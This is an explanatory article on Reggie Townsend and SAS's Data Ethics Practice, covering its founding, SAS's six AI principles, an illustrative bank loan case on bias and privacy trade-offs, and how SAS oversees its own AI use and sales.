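# Reggie Townsend and Trustworthy AI at SAS

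## How the Data Ethics Practice began and what it is charged with

SAS is a US software company based in Cary, North Carolina, that sells tools for analysing data and for building and running AI. Its customers include some of the country's largest banks and hospitals, as Axios reported in *SAS' data ethics chief talks about keeping an ethical eye on AI* (2023). A bank may use the software to decide on a loan or to check a payment for fraud, and a hospital may use it in planning care, so the software plays a part in decisions about people who never deal with SAS and may not know it exists.

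The Data Ethics Practice (DEP) is the SAS team that guides how the company applies its six published principles for AI. Reggie Townsend has led it from the start. SAS calls AI that follows those principles "trustworthy AI". Townsend told The Bridgecast, a business technology podcast, that he prefers the phrase to the more common "responsible AI" because "No one is going to sign up for irresponsible."

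### The basic terms

A model is a set of calculations, usually learned from past data, that turns an input into an output, such as a loan application into an estimate of the chance of default. A use case is the job someone gives a model. One language model might summarise meeting notes in one department and answer customers' questions about their mortgages in another, where a mistake would be far more serious. Townsend therefore argues in StationLM's podcast interview *Reggie Townsend* (2026) that organisations should govern use cases rather than models.

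Generative AI produces new text, images or code on request. It works by probability, so it can give a fluent answer that is false. Townsend doubts that it belongs in most work where an organisation cannot tolerate being wrong 5% of the time, as he explains in CIO&Leader's *AI Governance Is Not a Policy Exercise. It Is a Leadership Test*. An AI agent also takes actions across several steps, such as looking up a record, updating it and sending a message. He asks practical questions about agents, such as what data they can reach and what they bring back from outside the organisation.

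Bias is a systematic tilt in data or in a model's results. "Bias exists because humans exist," Townsend says in Techzine's *AI without ethics will never truly serve humanity*, and he does not think anyone can or should remove all of it. A medical treatment designed around women's biology, for example, is usefully biased. He asks technologists to flag bias that could do harm in the model's intended use, and to look for it as often as that use requires. A lender should check its loan models routinely, while a construction company may have less need to check.

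AI governance means the rules, roles, checks and records by which an organisation decides how AI may be used and who answers for it. Townsend's shorthand is "scaling judgment". People who know the right decision write it into policy and process so that colleagues who were not involved can make the same decision.

### Townsend's career and the founding of the practice

Townsend came to ethics from the commercial side of technology. He holds a bachelor's degree in electronics engineering and an MBA, and he worked at Motorola, IBM and Sun Microsystems before joining SAS in about 2015. His first job there was in professional services for life sciences customers. He said on The Health Pulse, SAS's health care podcast, that he put together deals, checked that customers got the right technology and made sure that SAS staff showed up and did the work. He then moved to cloud services. *Reggie Townsend*,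 an SXSW speaker biography, lists his previous SAS post as advisory consulting business development manager, covering cloud, consulting and managed services for health care and life sciences.

The Data Ethics Practice (DEP) probably dates from 2021, though neither SAS's announcements nor Townsend's interviews give a founding date. The best evidence is the Health Pulse Podcast episode *Creating a Healthier World with Ethical AI*, released on 13 December 2021. The host, Greg Horn, a SAS colleague, called the practice "newly formed" and said that SAS had recently asked Townsend to lead its creation. By April 2022, SAS was calling him the practice's director.

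Horn asked why SAS needed such a team. Townsend said its creation did not mean the company had been unethical for 45 years. He cited an "increasing market need" and said companies were getting into trouble over technology that people had used in ways nobody had planned. He mentioned hiring, lending, policing and criminal sentencing but named no firms. He said it was important for each employee to obey the law and act well, but AI "grows on itself", and SAS wanted one consistent approach to governing it. The approach would cover both how SAS designs its products and how it talks about the subject. The team, he said, was still working out the limits of its scope.

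SAS already had a programme called Data for Good, which applies data analysis to social causes. Townsend described it as corporate philanthropy and said the DEP was "principally distinct" because it built ethics "into our commercial interest". By his account, the practice had a business purpose from its first months. That doesn't necessarily make it insincere, since a lender that discriminates can lose customers and lawsuits. Giving up a sale for ethical reasons would be a harder test, but Townsend gave no example of SAS doing so in that interview.

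In May 2022, SAS announced a "responsible innovation initiative" guided by the DEP. The company used the term to mean attention to fairness at every step from idea to deployment, which is broader than checking algorithms for bias. The announcement included no budget, staff numbers or targets. Townsend had already listed the principles behind the initiative on the podcast five months earlier, and the announcement added a public commitment and a name.

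### The mandate

SAS describes the DEP as a team that works across departments. Its stated purpose is to help employees and customers use data and AI in ways that are fair, support people's well-being and leave them in control of their own choices. According to the launch announcement, its job within the company is to "counsel and coordinate" with research and development and other groups. This wording describes an advisory role, and the announcement does not explicitly give the team power to stop a product or a sale. The SXSW biography divides the work into advisory services and enablement, product strategy, and thought leadership.

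In late 2021, the team was reviewing how each product in the SAS portfolio reflected principles such as inclusivity and transparency. According to BigDATAwire's May 2023 interview, *Reggie Townsend Unpacks the SAS Approach to Responsible AI*, the DEP was also developing courses for every SAS employee. The courses contain few explicit instructions. Employees work through situations from their own jobs, such as whether to disclose something about a product's capabilities during a sales conversation, and the reasons for and against doing so.

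In SiliconANGLE's *How SAS champions responsible AI with ethical, transparent innovation* (2025), Townsend said that he also helps to "shepherd" oversight of AI in the company's own decisions, "from what we buy to what we sell". These include whether to offer a capability in a certain part of the world or sell to a certain kind of customer for a certain purpose.

The practice has less control over what customers do. SAS can help a bank find variables in its data that might carry bias, and it advises organisations on setting up their own AI oversight committees. But Townsend acknowledges that customers often make the decisions about loans and credit. The DEP can therefore influence those decisions only indirectly, through the design of the tool, the advice that goes with it and the choice of whom to sell to.

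Townsend's job also includes speaking at conferences, giving interviews and arguing for wider education about AI. He usually compares AI to electricity. People who aren't electricians still know not to stick a fork in a socket, and he wants the public to have similarly basic knowledge of AI. He told Axios in 2023 that rules will never outpace innovation, and he questioned whether governments should try to make them. He would let a technology develop under "a watchful eye" and harness it once it reaches a critical mass of users. This position suits a software vendor, but it gives little protection to people whom a system harms before it reaches critical mass. He has also said that ethics cannot be one company's concern, because everybody loses if SAS gets it right and Microsoft gets it wrong.

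### Starting with the most vulnerable

Townsend's rule is to ask first how a technology will affect the most vulnerable people it touches. He wants his team to pause over that question during design, development and deployment. He reasons that if those people come to no harm, everyone else is "generally going to be OK".

The example he gave in 2021 comes from his childhood. He grew up in a part of Chicago that was a food desert, though he did not know the term then. Grocery stores were rare and their produce was poor, while fried food and liquor were easy to find. His grandmother would go to a neighbouring town, where white people lived, for better groceries. Residents without transport ate what was nearby, a diet that raises the risk of high blood pressure and diabetes.

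Health data from such neighbourhoods will show more of these illnesses among Black patients. If the data include race but not food supply, a model trained on them can treat race as the cause of illness and repeat that mistake in its recommendations. A doctor or an insurer then attributes a patient's high risk to race, when the cause is the lack of a nearby grocery store. Townsend recommends bringing in the historical context and checking the facts behind the data before building on them.

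He attributes the whole difference in illness to food, which is a stronger claim than his example requires. Even if food supply explained only part of the gap, a model that attributed all of it to race would still mislead the people who rely on it.

In banking, the rule means asking who is most vulnerable when a bank decides on loans, and who is most vulnerable when a fraud check leads it to decline credit. The second question shows a weakness in the rule, because somebody still has to decide whose vulnerability counts for more. A looser fraud check spares honest customers from wrongful refusals, but it may let more fraud through, and fraud victims can be vulnerable too. In his more recent version, which he calls "ethical inquiry", Townsend asks of any AI project "for what purpose, to what end, and for whom might it fail?" The last part keeps the concern of 2021 without assuming that the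 team knows in advance which group is at risk.

### How the remit grew

Axios still called Townsend a director in March 2023. By May he was a vice president, and SAS had moved the Data for Good team from its marketing department into the DEP. In 2021 he had distinguished the team's work from the DEP's, describing it as philanthropy. The team runs an internal marketplace where employees can find projects that suit their skills. Volunteers on one project labelled data to help identify sea turtles in the Galápagos Islands. Townsend said the team's main work was telling stories about data used for the benefit of humanity, and that this would continue with more emphasis on human-centred AI.

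The larger change came in 2026. SAS's author biography, *Reggie Townsend*, gives his title as Vice President of AI Ethics, Governance and Social Impact. The original team, now the Data & AI Ethics Practice, is one of five areas under him. The others are AI & Society, AI Governance Advisory, a group of programmes on standards, regulation and risk, and Accessible & Adaptive AI. His title seems to have changed during the year, since AI Magazine (2026) still printed the old one in February. SAS does not use the new title consistently, and called him "Vice President, Data Ethics" in a September release.

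Townsend's team advises SAS on the ethics of its products and also conceived one of them, SAS AI Navigator. SAS made this online service for AI governance available in October (SAS, 2026).

### Outside roles

Since 2022, Townsend has served on the board of EqualAI, a US nonprofit that works to reduce unconscious bias in the development and use of AI. The organisation's podcast, *In AI We Trust?*, describes him as an adviser who guides participants in EqualAI's Badge Program and as a co-author of its guide to designing an AI governance framework.

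In April 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed Townsend to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president. He was one of its first 27 members, alongside people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, and from universities, nonprofits and the labour movement. Miriam Vogel, who also runs EqualAI, chaired the committee. Townsend said in BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2023* (2023) that he worked on two subcommittees, one on preparing the workforce for an AI-driven economy and the other on how government could use AI to benefit citizens.

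He is most likely no longer a member, but neither SAS nor the government has made plain when his service ended. Terms last three years, and the Secretary of Commerce may grant a second, so his first would have run out in spring 2025. SAS lists him as a current member on its responsible innovation page, and AI Magazine did the same in February 2026, but both also give his old job title, which suggests the text is old. In its newer biography, SAS writes that he "has advised" the White House, and The Bridgecast writes that he "previously served". NIST's official page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, had no membership list and no scheduled meetings in July 2026.

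## The six principles and where they conflict

SAS publishes six principles for AI, each with a one-line definition. The definitions below come from SAS's responsible innovation page. The last column draws on *Embedding responsible innovation* (2023), a SAS post by DEP data scientist Vrushali Sawant that ties each principle to a developer's work.

| Principle | SAS's definition | What it asks of a developer |
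|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | "Promote human well-being, human agency and equity." | Decide which steps a person must complete or approve, and take care before handing decisions to AI |
| Inclusivity | "Ensure accessibility and include diverse perspectives and experiences." | Look for gaps and odd patterns in the data before training a model on them |
| Accountability | "Proactively identify and mitigate adverse impacts." | Set up a workflow in which people approve and annotate decision processes and can audit them later |
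| Transparency | "Openly communicate intended use, risks and how decisions are made." | Trace where the data came from and explain results in plain language |
| Robustness | "Operate reliably and safely, while managing potential risks throughout a life cycle." | Test the model on a range of realistic inputs and keep monitoring it in use |
| Privacy and security | "Protect the use and application of an individual's data." | Flag data that could identify a person, and mask the values where necessary |

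Human-centricity and inclusivity are easy to confuse. Human-centricity concerns how a system affects people and whether they keep control over their own lives, while inclusivity concerns who can use the system and whose experience went into building it. A bank fails on inclusivity if a blind applicant cannot use its online loan form. If the form works well but no employee can overturn a refusal, the bank has failed on human-centricity.

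Transparency means telling people what a system is for, what could go wrong and how it reaches a decision, while accountability means doing something about the harm it causes. A lender that published an honest account of a discriminatory model and kept using it would be transparent but not accountable. In *Responsible innovation* (2022), a Global Government Forum partner article, Townsend says everyone involved is accountable, from data collection to the final decision. He also asks them to "remediate" harm, which the one-line definition leaves out.

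Robustness is about whether the system works, and privacy and security are about whether people's data are safe. A bank can leak applicants' salaries while its loan model predicts defaults accurately for years, or guard its data well but rely on a model that fails in the first recession. The principles overlap when an attacker makes a model misbehave. Townsend's article puts deliberate interference under privacy and security, although customers would experience it as a failure of robustness.

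### Where fairness fits

Fairness is not one of the six principles, although SAS uses the word often. SAS promised "equity and fairness at every step" when it launched its responsible innovation initiative in 2022. Sawant's post mentions fairness under human-centricity, as something designers should embrace, and under robustness, as something to monitor once a model is in use. Inclusivity deals with one cause of unfairness, incomplete data.

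This arrangement makes it harder for a team to treat fairness as a single item on a checklist, but it also leaves the word undefined. A bank could call its lending fair if it approves the same share of men and women, or if, among applicants who would have repaid, it refuses the same share of men and women. A model can pass either test and fail the other, and SAS's definitions don't specify which to use.

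### Townsend's three questions

Townsend asks three questions about any AI project: for what purpose, to what end, and for whom might it fail? In CIO&Leader, he explains that the purpose is the reason for doing the project, while the end is how far the organisation will take it and what would count as success. The third question means identifying the people the project could hurt. If leaders find harm "at any level", he wants them to rethink the project or reduce the harm. In StationLM's transcript of the Scouting for Growth podcast, he says that people who cannot answer the questions should probably slow down or stop until they can.

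The questions are more likely than the principles to lead a team to drop a project. Most of the principles describe how to build a system well, and a team could follow them while building something nobody needs. But Townsend doesn't say how much harm should stop a project. Every lending model wrongly refuses some applicants, so causing some harm can't be enough to rule a model out, and a bank still has to decide how much is too much.

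### An illustrative case: a bank's loan model

A fictional bank wants a model to screen personal loan applications. It trains the model on ten years of its own lending data, using income, debts, payment history and postcode.

The purpose of a bank's lending model might be faster answers, lower losses or more lending to people the bank used to refuse, and each would require a somewhat different model. Its effect on applicants depends on whether it advises a loan officer or refuses people automatically. The model is most likely to fail people the bank has rarely lent to, because the bank has little record of how they repay.

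The principles guide much of what else the bank does. The bank looks for groups missing from its data and makes sure everyone can use the application form. An officer can overturn a refusal, a named manager answers for the model, and refused applicants learn the main reasons. The bank tests the model on data from a recession and collects no personal details the decision doesn't need. These measures don't conflict until the bank tries to check for racial bias.

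Suppose that 1,000 white applicants and 1,000 Black applicants would have repaid their loans, and the model refuses 100 of the white applicants and 200 of the Black applicants. The overall rate of wrongful refusals is 15%, which may look acceptable. The bank can see the gap only if it knows each applicant's race. Leaving race out of the model doesn't solve the problem, because postcode can stand in for it. So equity gives the bank a reason to record race, and privacy gives it a reason not to. (A real check would be harder still. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate this.)

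Townsend accepts such conflicts, writing in the 2022 article that people manage and negotiate ethical tensions rather than solve them. He also told SiliconANGLE that human-centricity is the first principle SAS focuses on. That ranking doesn't help the bank much, because both options protect people. The bias check protects applicants from discrimination, and privacy protects them from misuse of a sensitive record.

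Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, offer more help. They take six conditions from medical ethics for overriding one principle in favour of another:

- The justification for the favoured principle is stronger.
- The override has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
- No morally better alternative exists.
- The infringement is as small as the purpose allows.
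- The people responsible keep the side effects to a minimum.
- They treat everyone affected impartially.

Under these conditions the bank could justify a narrow exception to privacy. It could invite applicants to state their race and keep the answers from the model and the loan officers. A small audit team would use the answers for the bias check and then delete them. If few applicants answered, the check might have no realistic chance of finding the gap. The bank could then estimate race from names and addresses, but that is less accurate and takes away applicants' choice about whether to disclose their race.

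The conditions still require judgement. Sanderson and colleagues point out that two teams could settle the same conflict differently, because one might seek the greatest total benefit and the other the greatest benefit to the worst-off. Townsend's rule of starting with the most vulnerable puts him closer to the second team. It would probably lead him to support the check, although a leak of the race data could hurt the applicants the bank meant to protect.

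### Banks and the black box

Transparency can conflict with performance when a model that is hard to explain works better than one people understand. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical system that identifies bank customers by voice. Switching to a deep neural network, a model with many layers, raises accuracy by 5% but makes the results harder to explain.

Many bankers say they would make a trade of this kind. FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries for SAS and Microsoft in June and July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 63% would be willing to use a "black-box" model, which gives little or no insight into its decisions, if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. 10% said AI already made credit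 or risk decisions by itself at scale in their bank, and 76% expected this within five years. Only 18% had fully operational, embedded governance for their AI models.

SAS (2026) announced the results under a headline that banks expect to hand decisions to AI "even if they can't explain them". The headline combines answers to two separate questions, and an executive can expect autonomous lending while still insisting on explainable models. The 63% were answering a hypothetical question, so the figure doesn't measure how many banks lend this way today. SAS also sells governance tools, so it benefits from evidence that banks lack them.

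More worryingly, Gibson (2026) reported in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* that 92% of respondents said at least one large language model at their institution had already been built or was running outside formal governance. A bank that doesn't keep track of a model will struggle to explain the model's decisions to a customer, however simple the model is.

SAS's main argument against black boxes is commercial, so it fails if a black box turns out to be profitable. Anselmo Marmonti, the company's vice president for risk, fraud and compliance, warns in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) that a model nobody can govern "may ultimately destroy more value than it creates".

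The ethical choice is harder. Suppose a black-box loan model wrongly refuses 80 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants, and an explainable one wrongly refuses 100. With the black box, 20 more people get loans, but the 80 who are refused can't find out what to correct or whether they have grounds to complain. SAS's definition of transparency counts against the black box but doesn't specify how much accuracy a bank should give up.

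SAS's *AI Ethics Part 2* (2023), an employee's guide to the principles, says loan refusals should be "as transparent as possible". It lists methods for estimating which factors most affected a model's result. Such an estimate may give an applicant a usable reason, but it only approximates how the model reached its decision.

### Bias and the duty to flag it

Townsend asks technologists to flag bias that could do harm in a model's intended use, since nobody can remove all of it. Particular biases are still worth reducing, though he is right that data about people will always contain some bias. The fictional bank may be able to narrow the gap between 100 and 200 wrongful refusals, even though it can't make its lending history neutral. BI Platform's *Five key questions to ask when developing trustworthy AI models* describes ways to reduce bias before, during and after training. Townsend told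 CIO&Leader that a bias review should help a team choose how to mitigate what it finds, so he wants teams to do more than flag bias.

His medical example of useful bias is an easy case, because a patient's sex can directly affect whether a treatment works. Lending is less clear-cut, because an applicant's postcode may help predict default but also carry the effects of past discrimination, so using it can help the bank while harming the applicant. Townsend told Axios that SAS alerts customers to such variables. A bank can still keep the variable after seeing the warning.

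Checking a model for its intended use is sensible, as long as that use stays the same. A bank that checks a model for car loans and later uses it for mortgages needs to check it again.

### People in the lead

Townsend allows no exceptions on accountability. "Humans are accountable for what humans create," he said on Scouting for Growth, and he applied this to AI agents that act without a direct instruction. He rejects legal personhood for AI because he thinks it would let people blame the technology and would give its designers even more power. When the host asked how a person could manage 10,000 agents, he said an organisation should work out how to govern them or stop until it can.

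This establishes that people are responsible but doesn't identify which people. In the loan case, a vendor supplied the software, the bank trained the model, a manager approved it and an officer told the applicant about the refusal. Townsend holds designers, deployers and users all accountable. A refused applicant needs to know which of them can correct the mistake. The Australian government's AI principles, which Sanderson and colleagues summarise, include a separate principle of contestability, under which people significantly affected by a system should have a timely way to challenge it. SAS's six definitions contain nothing equivalent.

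Law can settle part of this. Townsend points to the EU's AI Act, which gives different duties to companies that provide AI and those that deploy it. A company that alters a product and resells it may become a provider itself.

He also wants people to be "in the lead" and not just "in the loop". Being in the loop usually means a person approves or rejects what the system proposes. In a July 2026 statement from SAS, Townsend said oversight cannot be "a ceremonial checkpoint" at the end of an automated process, and that people need to be involved in designing, governing and using systems. In 2023, he had warned in BigDATAwire about automation bias, the tendency to assume that a technical system is more likely to be right. For example, a loan officer who sees the model's score first and has 200 files to clear will probably agree with it. Townsend's later position improves on Sawant's 2023 post,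 which relied partly on required human approval.

Keeping humans in the lead could also demand less of a bank. Its executives could set the lending rules once a year, let the model refuse thousands of people and still say that humans were in charge. To protect applicants, the bank would need both people who set the limits and an officer with the time and authority to overturn a refusal.

### Generative AI and the near-100% standard

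Townsend told CIO&Leader in March 2026 that generative AI could sometimes serve in mission-critical work, "but largely not". He said such work needs accuracy close to 100%, not 95%, and he expected serious chief information officers to rely more on predictive models. In July he made a similar distinction between probabilistic systems and deterministic ones, which always give the same output for the same input. He generally prefers deterministic systems for health and financial services, and gave the example of an app that shows a bank balance.

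The app can get a bank balance right every time because a balance is a sum, but a loan decision is a forecast. A credit model may give an applicant the same score on every run, yet the score is still an estimate of probability. If 100 applicants each have a 5% chance of default and the model estimates that chance perfectly, about five of them will still default. A bank that approves all 100 will be wrong about roughly 5% of them, and Townsend says that error rate is unacceptable in critical work, so the predictive models he prefers don't meet his standard in lending.

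A better argument for his caution is that generative models are harder to test thoroughly than credit models. A credit model outputs a single number, and a bank can test it on thousands of past loans to learn how often it errs. A generative model can make many more kinds of mistake, including inventing facts in convincing prose. The risk depends on how the model is used, and a language model that summarises an application for an officer to check poses less risk than one that refuses the loan. Townsend's advice to govern use cases handles this better than a general rule about generative AI.

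He gave no source for the 95% figure and said the technology may improve. Banks are already using it, though. Gibson reported that 82% of the executives in the FT Longitude survey said their organisations used generative AI for decision-making.

### Whether the principles settle anything

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noted that at least 84 initiatives had published principles or similar statements for AI. He argues that these statements agree so readily because words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are vague enough for people with opposing views to accept. The disagreement returns when developers have to turn those words into requirements. Medicine also works from broad principles, but doctors share the aim of helping the patient, follow professional norms developed over centuries, have tested ways of putting principles into practice, and can lose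 their licences. Mittelstadt finds that AI development lacks all of this.

SAS's list is certainly not distinctive. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted its own AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions endorse them. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five principles:

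- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Most of the OECD's principles overlap with SAS's six principles. The clearest difference is that the OECD names fairness, human rights and the rule of law, which don't appear in SAS's one-line definitions.

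Townsend conceded to BigDATAwire in May 2023 that other organisations use much of the same language, but said "it's the culture that makes the difference". Staff training at SAS accordingly includes cases in which the principles are hard to apply. He was not replying to Mittelstadt, but a meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites partly supports him. It found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them, and Townsend's answer does not cover enforcement.

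Mittelstadt also complains that ethics initiatives rarely question whether an application is legitimate. Townsend raises that question when he asks "for what purpose?", but SAS or its customer still answers it.

Mittelstadt is right about conflicts in the loan case, because the six principles could not settle whether the bank should record race. The principles are more useful for catching omissions, such as a model nobody is responsible for or a refusal without a reason. Lenders face more outside pressure than most users of AI, because the law sometimes requires them to explain their decisions. Where no such law applies, a refused applicant has to rely on the lender to enforce its own principles.

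## How SAS says it oversees its own AI

SAS says it enforces its principles through a structure it calls the QUAD, which has four parts: oversight, operations, compliance and culture. An earlier version of SAS's responsible innovation page called operations "platform" and compliance "controls", but gave the same descriptions. In 2026, the Bridgecast listed "regulations" in place of compliance.

### What each part does

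Suppose a hospital group asks SAS to build a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments.

Before SAS commits itself, the people responsible for oversight advise the company's leaders on sales, consulting, product development and procurement that involve AI. In the hospital's case, they would ask whether SAS should take the job at all. The answer might depend on whether the hospital plans to send extra reminders to patients it expects to miss appointments, or to double-book their slots.

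Operations decides what SAS builds. It works out what customers want and develops technology that fits the market, SAS's other products, the law and the ethics principles. Ethics is therefore one of several considerations, and it mainly affects a release through the design, such as whether the hospital's tool includes a bias check.

Compliance monitors and audits whether products and services follow the principles, and checks them for problems before SAS releases them. That gives it a chance to delay a release, but SAS describes the task as identifying "mitigation needs", which sounds more like listing fixes than blocking a release.

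Culture covers shared knowledge and habits, and it has no fixed place in the process. It affects a sale or a consulting job when the employee talking to the customer notices that something is wrong.

### Who sits on the oversight body

The main oversight body is the AI Oversight Committee. *The SAS Approach to the EU AI Act* describes its members as experienced staff from various departments and regions, while Townsend calls them executives. SAS does not name them or say how many there are. The committee meets regularly, reviews AI projects, assesses compliance and recommends improvements. It covers both the AI SAS uses and the AI it develops, and reports directly to the company's executive leadership team.

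No public source shows that the committee can stop a project. In 2025, Techzine's interviewer asked Townsend whether he had a veto over product releases. He replied that he "never wanted to show up as the police" and described the committee as a buffer and "a recommendation engine" for the most senior leaders. The power to stop a project therefore seems to lie with them. SAS still says that the committee has influenced key decisions and internal policies, but it does not say which ones.

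SAS takes a much firmer position on practices that the law clearly bans. The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices, such as AI that purposefully manipulates or deceives people. SAS says it screens new products for these practices during development, and its contracts forbid customers from using its software for them. A working group of SAS staff also reviewed existing products and plans and found no violations. Its members made inquiries in their own departments, so the review depended on colleagues knowing about and reporting any problems.

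Townsend said on Scouting for Growth in July 2026 that compliance "reports up through me", and that he had widened the team's work to include standards and risk intelligence. He probably meant compliance with AI rules, not the whole company's legal compliance. According to SAS, he also runs the ethics practice and the advisory service for customers. This makes it easier for the teams to work together, but the people who audit against the ethics principles have the same boss as the people who promote them.

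### Two requests in two hours

In 2025, Townsend told reporters about two requests he had recently received within two hours of each other, according to ITPro's *Public trust has become the new currency for AI innovation*. One employee wanted to use ChatGPT for account planning, the work of deciding how to serve and sell to an existing customer. Another wanted to use a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for internal workflows.

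Two requests a day would come to about 40 a month, assuming 20 working days. One day is weak evidence for a monthly rate, but Townsend said such days were becoming normal. The estimate also leaves out AI that arrives without a request, when a supplier adds it to software the company already has.

If a committee of ten people spent half an hour on each request, 40 requests a month would take 200 hours of staff time. Townsend said he had "zero desire" to know about every use of AI at SAS. He concluded that every organisation needs internal policies, which let employees settle routine questions without waiting for a ruling.

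SAS's generative AI policy requires employees to review the output for accuracy and unintended bias, protect confidential information and respect people's privacy. They must also disclose their use of AI when not doing so would mislead someone. SAS also says in *Trust in AI at SAS* that it reviews generative AI tools before adopting them.

Under these rules, the ChatGPT request would probably depend on what the employee wanted to type in. An account plan may contain a customer's budget or contract terms, which SAS has promised to protect. The DeepSeek request would depend partly on where the model ran. DeepSeek lets other companies download its models, so SAS could run one on its own machines without sending data to DeepSeek. ITPro did not report what SAS decided in either case.

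A policy should leave the committee with fewer and harder cases, but somebody still has to judge whether a tool is safe enough or whether an employee's review was "meaningful". Townsend also sees a financial reason to look at requests together. He told CIO&Leader in 2026 that SAS was collecting use cases from its business functions because a tool that marketing has developed might also serve finance, saving the cost of another supplier.

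### Training and "plays"

The culture part of the QUAD influences sales mainly through the staff training described earlier, in which employees work through dilemmas from their own jobs. BigDATAwire reported in 2023 that Townsend wants employees to recognise an ethical risk as it arises, ideally "at the point of transaction".

A SAS salesperson might know that a fraud model works less well for customers with short credit histories, but the buyer might not ask about it. Mentioning the weakness might lose SAS the sale, but if the salesperson keeps quiet, the bank might block honest customers' payments.

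Discussing such dilemmas helps staff prepare for unforeseen cases, but some questions should be settled by an explicit rule. A salesperson with a quarterly target has a reason to find the arguments for silence convincing. Requiring staff to disclose a model's known weaknesses would protect the customer better, and would also protect the salesperson from a manager who wanted the deal.

SAS has added other kinds of training since then. Its company-wide compliance course covers the basics of AI and its ethics, and users of certain generative AI tools must take a course on the tool they use. Customer-facing staff have their own series on responsible innovation. The DEP also runs a network of AI Ethics Ambassadors, whose job is to promote ethical practice within the company. SAS gives no figures on whether any of this has changed what employees do.

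In 2026, Townsend described a newer SAS programme of "plays", which are guides to using AI responsibly in a particular role. They cover how a developer might bring AI into the development cycle, how a marketer might generate content and how finance or human resources might use AI, for example in recruiting. SAS had started with only a couple. The approach fits his view that organisations should govern use cases, because ranking job applicants with a language model can do harm that drafting a slogan with one can't.

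In the same interview, in March 2026, he said it would be hard to find any organisation that has "truly operationalised" responsible AI, and that SAS was still in the process. SAS had launched its responsible innovation initiative almost four years earlier. He also complained that when people talk about putting responsible AI into practice, they often mean telling others what to do. That criticism could also apply to SAS, which sells governance tools and advises customers on their use.

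### Why Townsend wants companies to check themselves

Townsend's case for internal oversight starts from the limits of law. He told Axios in 2023 that regulation would never outrun innovation. In the later Techzine interview, he said that rules work better for a stable technology than for an emerging one. As an example, he questioned whether the amount of computation behind a model is still a good measure of its potential for harm. The AI Act uses this measure for the largest general-purpose models.

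He also told CIO&Leader that some unethical acts are legal and some ethical ones are illegal. A company that only asks its lawyers whether it may sell a product will therefore miss some of the harm the product could do.

Both points are sound, so a company does need to exercise judgement beyond the law. But it doesn't follow that its own judgement is enough. Even when legislation is slow, a company can hire an outside auditor.

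Townsend accepts a role for government in overseeing AI. In his statement to a US Senate forum, *Written Statement of Reggie Townsend*, Townsend (2023) asked the government to aim for standards that include bias detection, explainability, monitoring and decisions that others can audit. He wanted a way to "trust but verify" AI. He has also criticised AI companies that warned governments of an existential threat and then objected when Europe passed a law. He told Techzine that companies should let government do its job.

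Townsend has changed how he describes governance's effect on speed. "Governance does slow us down," he said in SiliconANGLE's *Unlocking the power of AI while safeguarding personal data sovereignty* (2023), and he defended the delay by comparing it to a speed limit. In March 2026, he told CIO&Leader that governance "accelerates innovation by providing direction and clarity". Both can be true, because a review delays the project under review while clear rules save time on later ones. He was more candid in 2023 about projects that ought not to go ahead, which governance should slow down or stop.

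### A company judging its own sales

An obvious objection to this internal review is that SAS earns money from the sales it reviews. The committee advises executives who are responsible for revenue, and it has no published power to overrule them. When Townsend explained the need for internal review to Axios, he listed regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks, which are all risks to SAS. These often overlap with harm to other people, but a product could hurt people who have no lawyer and get no press coverage.

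Townsend answered the charge of self-interest by telling Techzine that companies that act only for themselves have limited markets, because nobody wants to buy something that isn't in their interest. He compared them to a podcast that loses its listeners because it offers them nothing. His argument holds when the buyer is the person who would be harmed. But a loan applicant doesn't choose the bank's software and usually can't tell who made it, so SAS has little market incentive to protect the applicant unless the bank or a regulator insists.

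In CIO&Leader's *The greatest risk with Gen AI isn’t the tech, its misplaced trust*, Townsend says SAS has a "duty to care" and that revenue should not be the guiding objective of ethical behaviour. That is a stronger commitment than the commercial case he made when the DEP was new.

Research on ethics staff at other companies gives some reason for doubt. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues studied workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They found that company policies often had little connection with practice. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and had difficulty expressing ethics in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Workers who raised ethical problems took on personal risk, especially if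 they came from marginalised groups.

SAS looks better than this in some respects. The DEP has had the same leader since it began, its remit has grown, and the oversight committee has direct access to the company's top executives. The problem of metrics remains, because SAS can calculate the value of a lost sale but can't easily count the people a cancelled product would have hurt.

The finding about personal risk bears on Townsend's wish to spread responsibility. He said on the podcast Scouting for Growth that compliance should not rest on one team, since governance then becomes somebody else's job. But an account manager who shares that responsibility may have to question a deal their boss wants. Sharing responsibility can also leave gaps. The podcast's host, Sabine van der Linden, said that errors get into consultants' reports because everyone on a project assumes somebody else has checked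 for them.

### What SAS has not published

SAS does not appear to have published any example of a project or sale that it refused on ethical grounds, the results of any audit against its principles, or an outside review of its oversight committee. CIO&Leader asked Townsend whether SAS's audits of AI models would be public or independently verified. He replied that SAS was not in a position to audit generative models that other companies had built, and pointed to the explainability features in SAS's software. He did not say whether the audits would be public.

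Outside checks exist for related matters. The analyst firm Chartis (2026) reviewed SAS's governance products, but not how SAS governs itself. *SAS Compliance Frameworks and Certifications* describes standards for information security, quality management and the environment, among others. It does not list ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, under which an outside auditor can certify a company's AI oversight system. SAS has also signed the European Commission's voluntary AI Pact and says that signatories are to provide updates on their progress.

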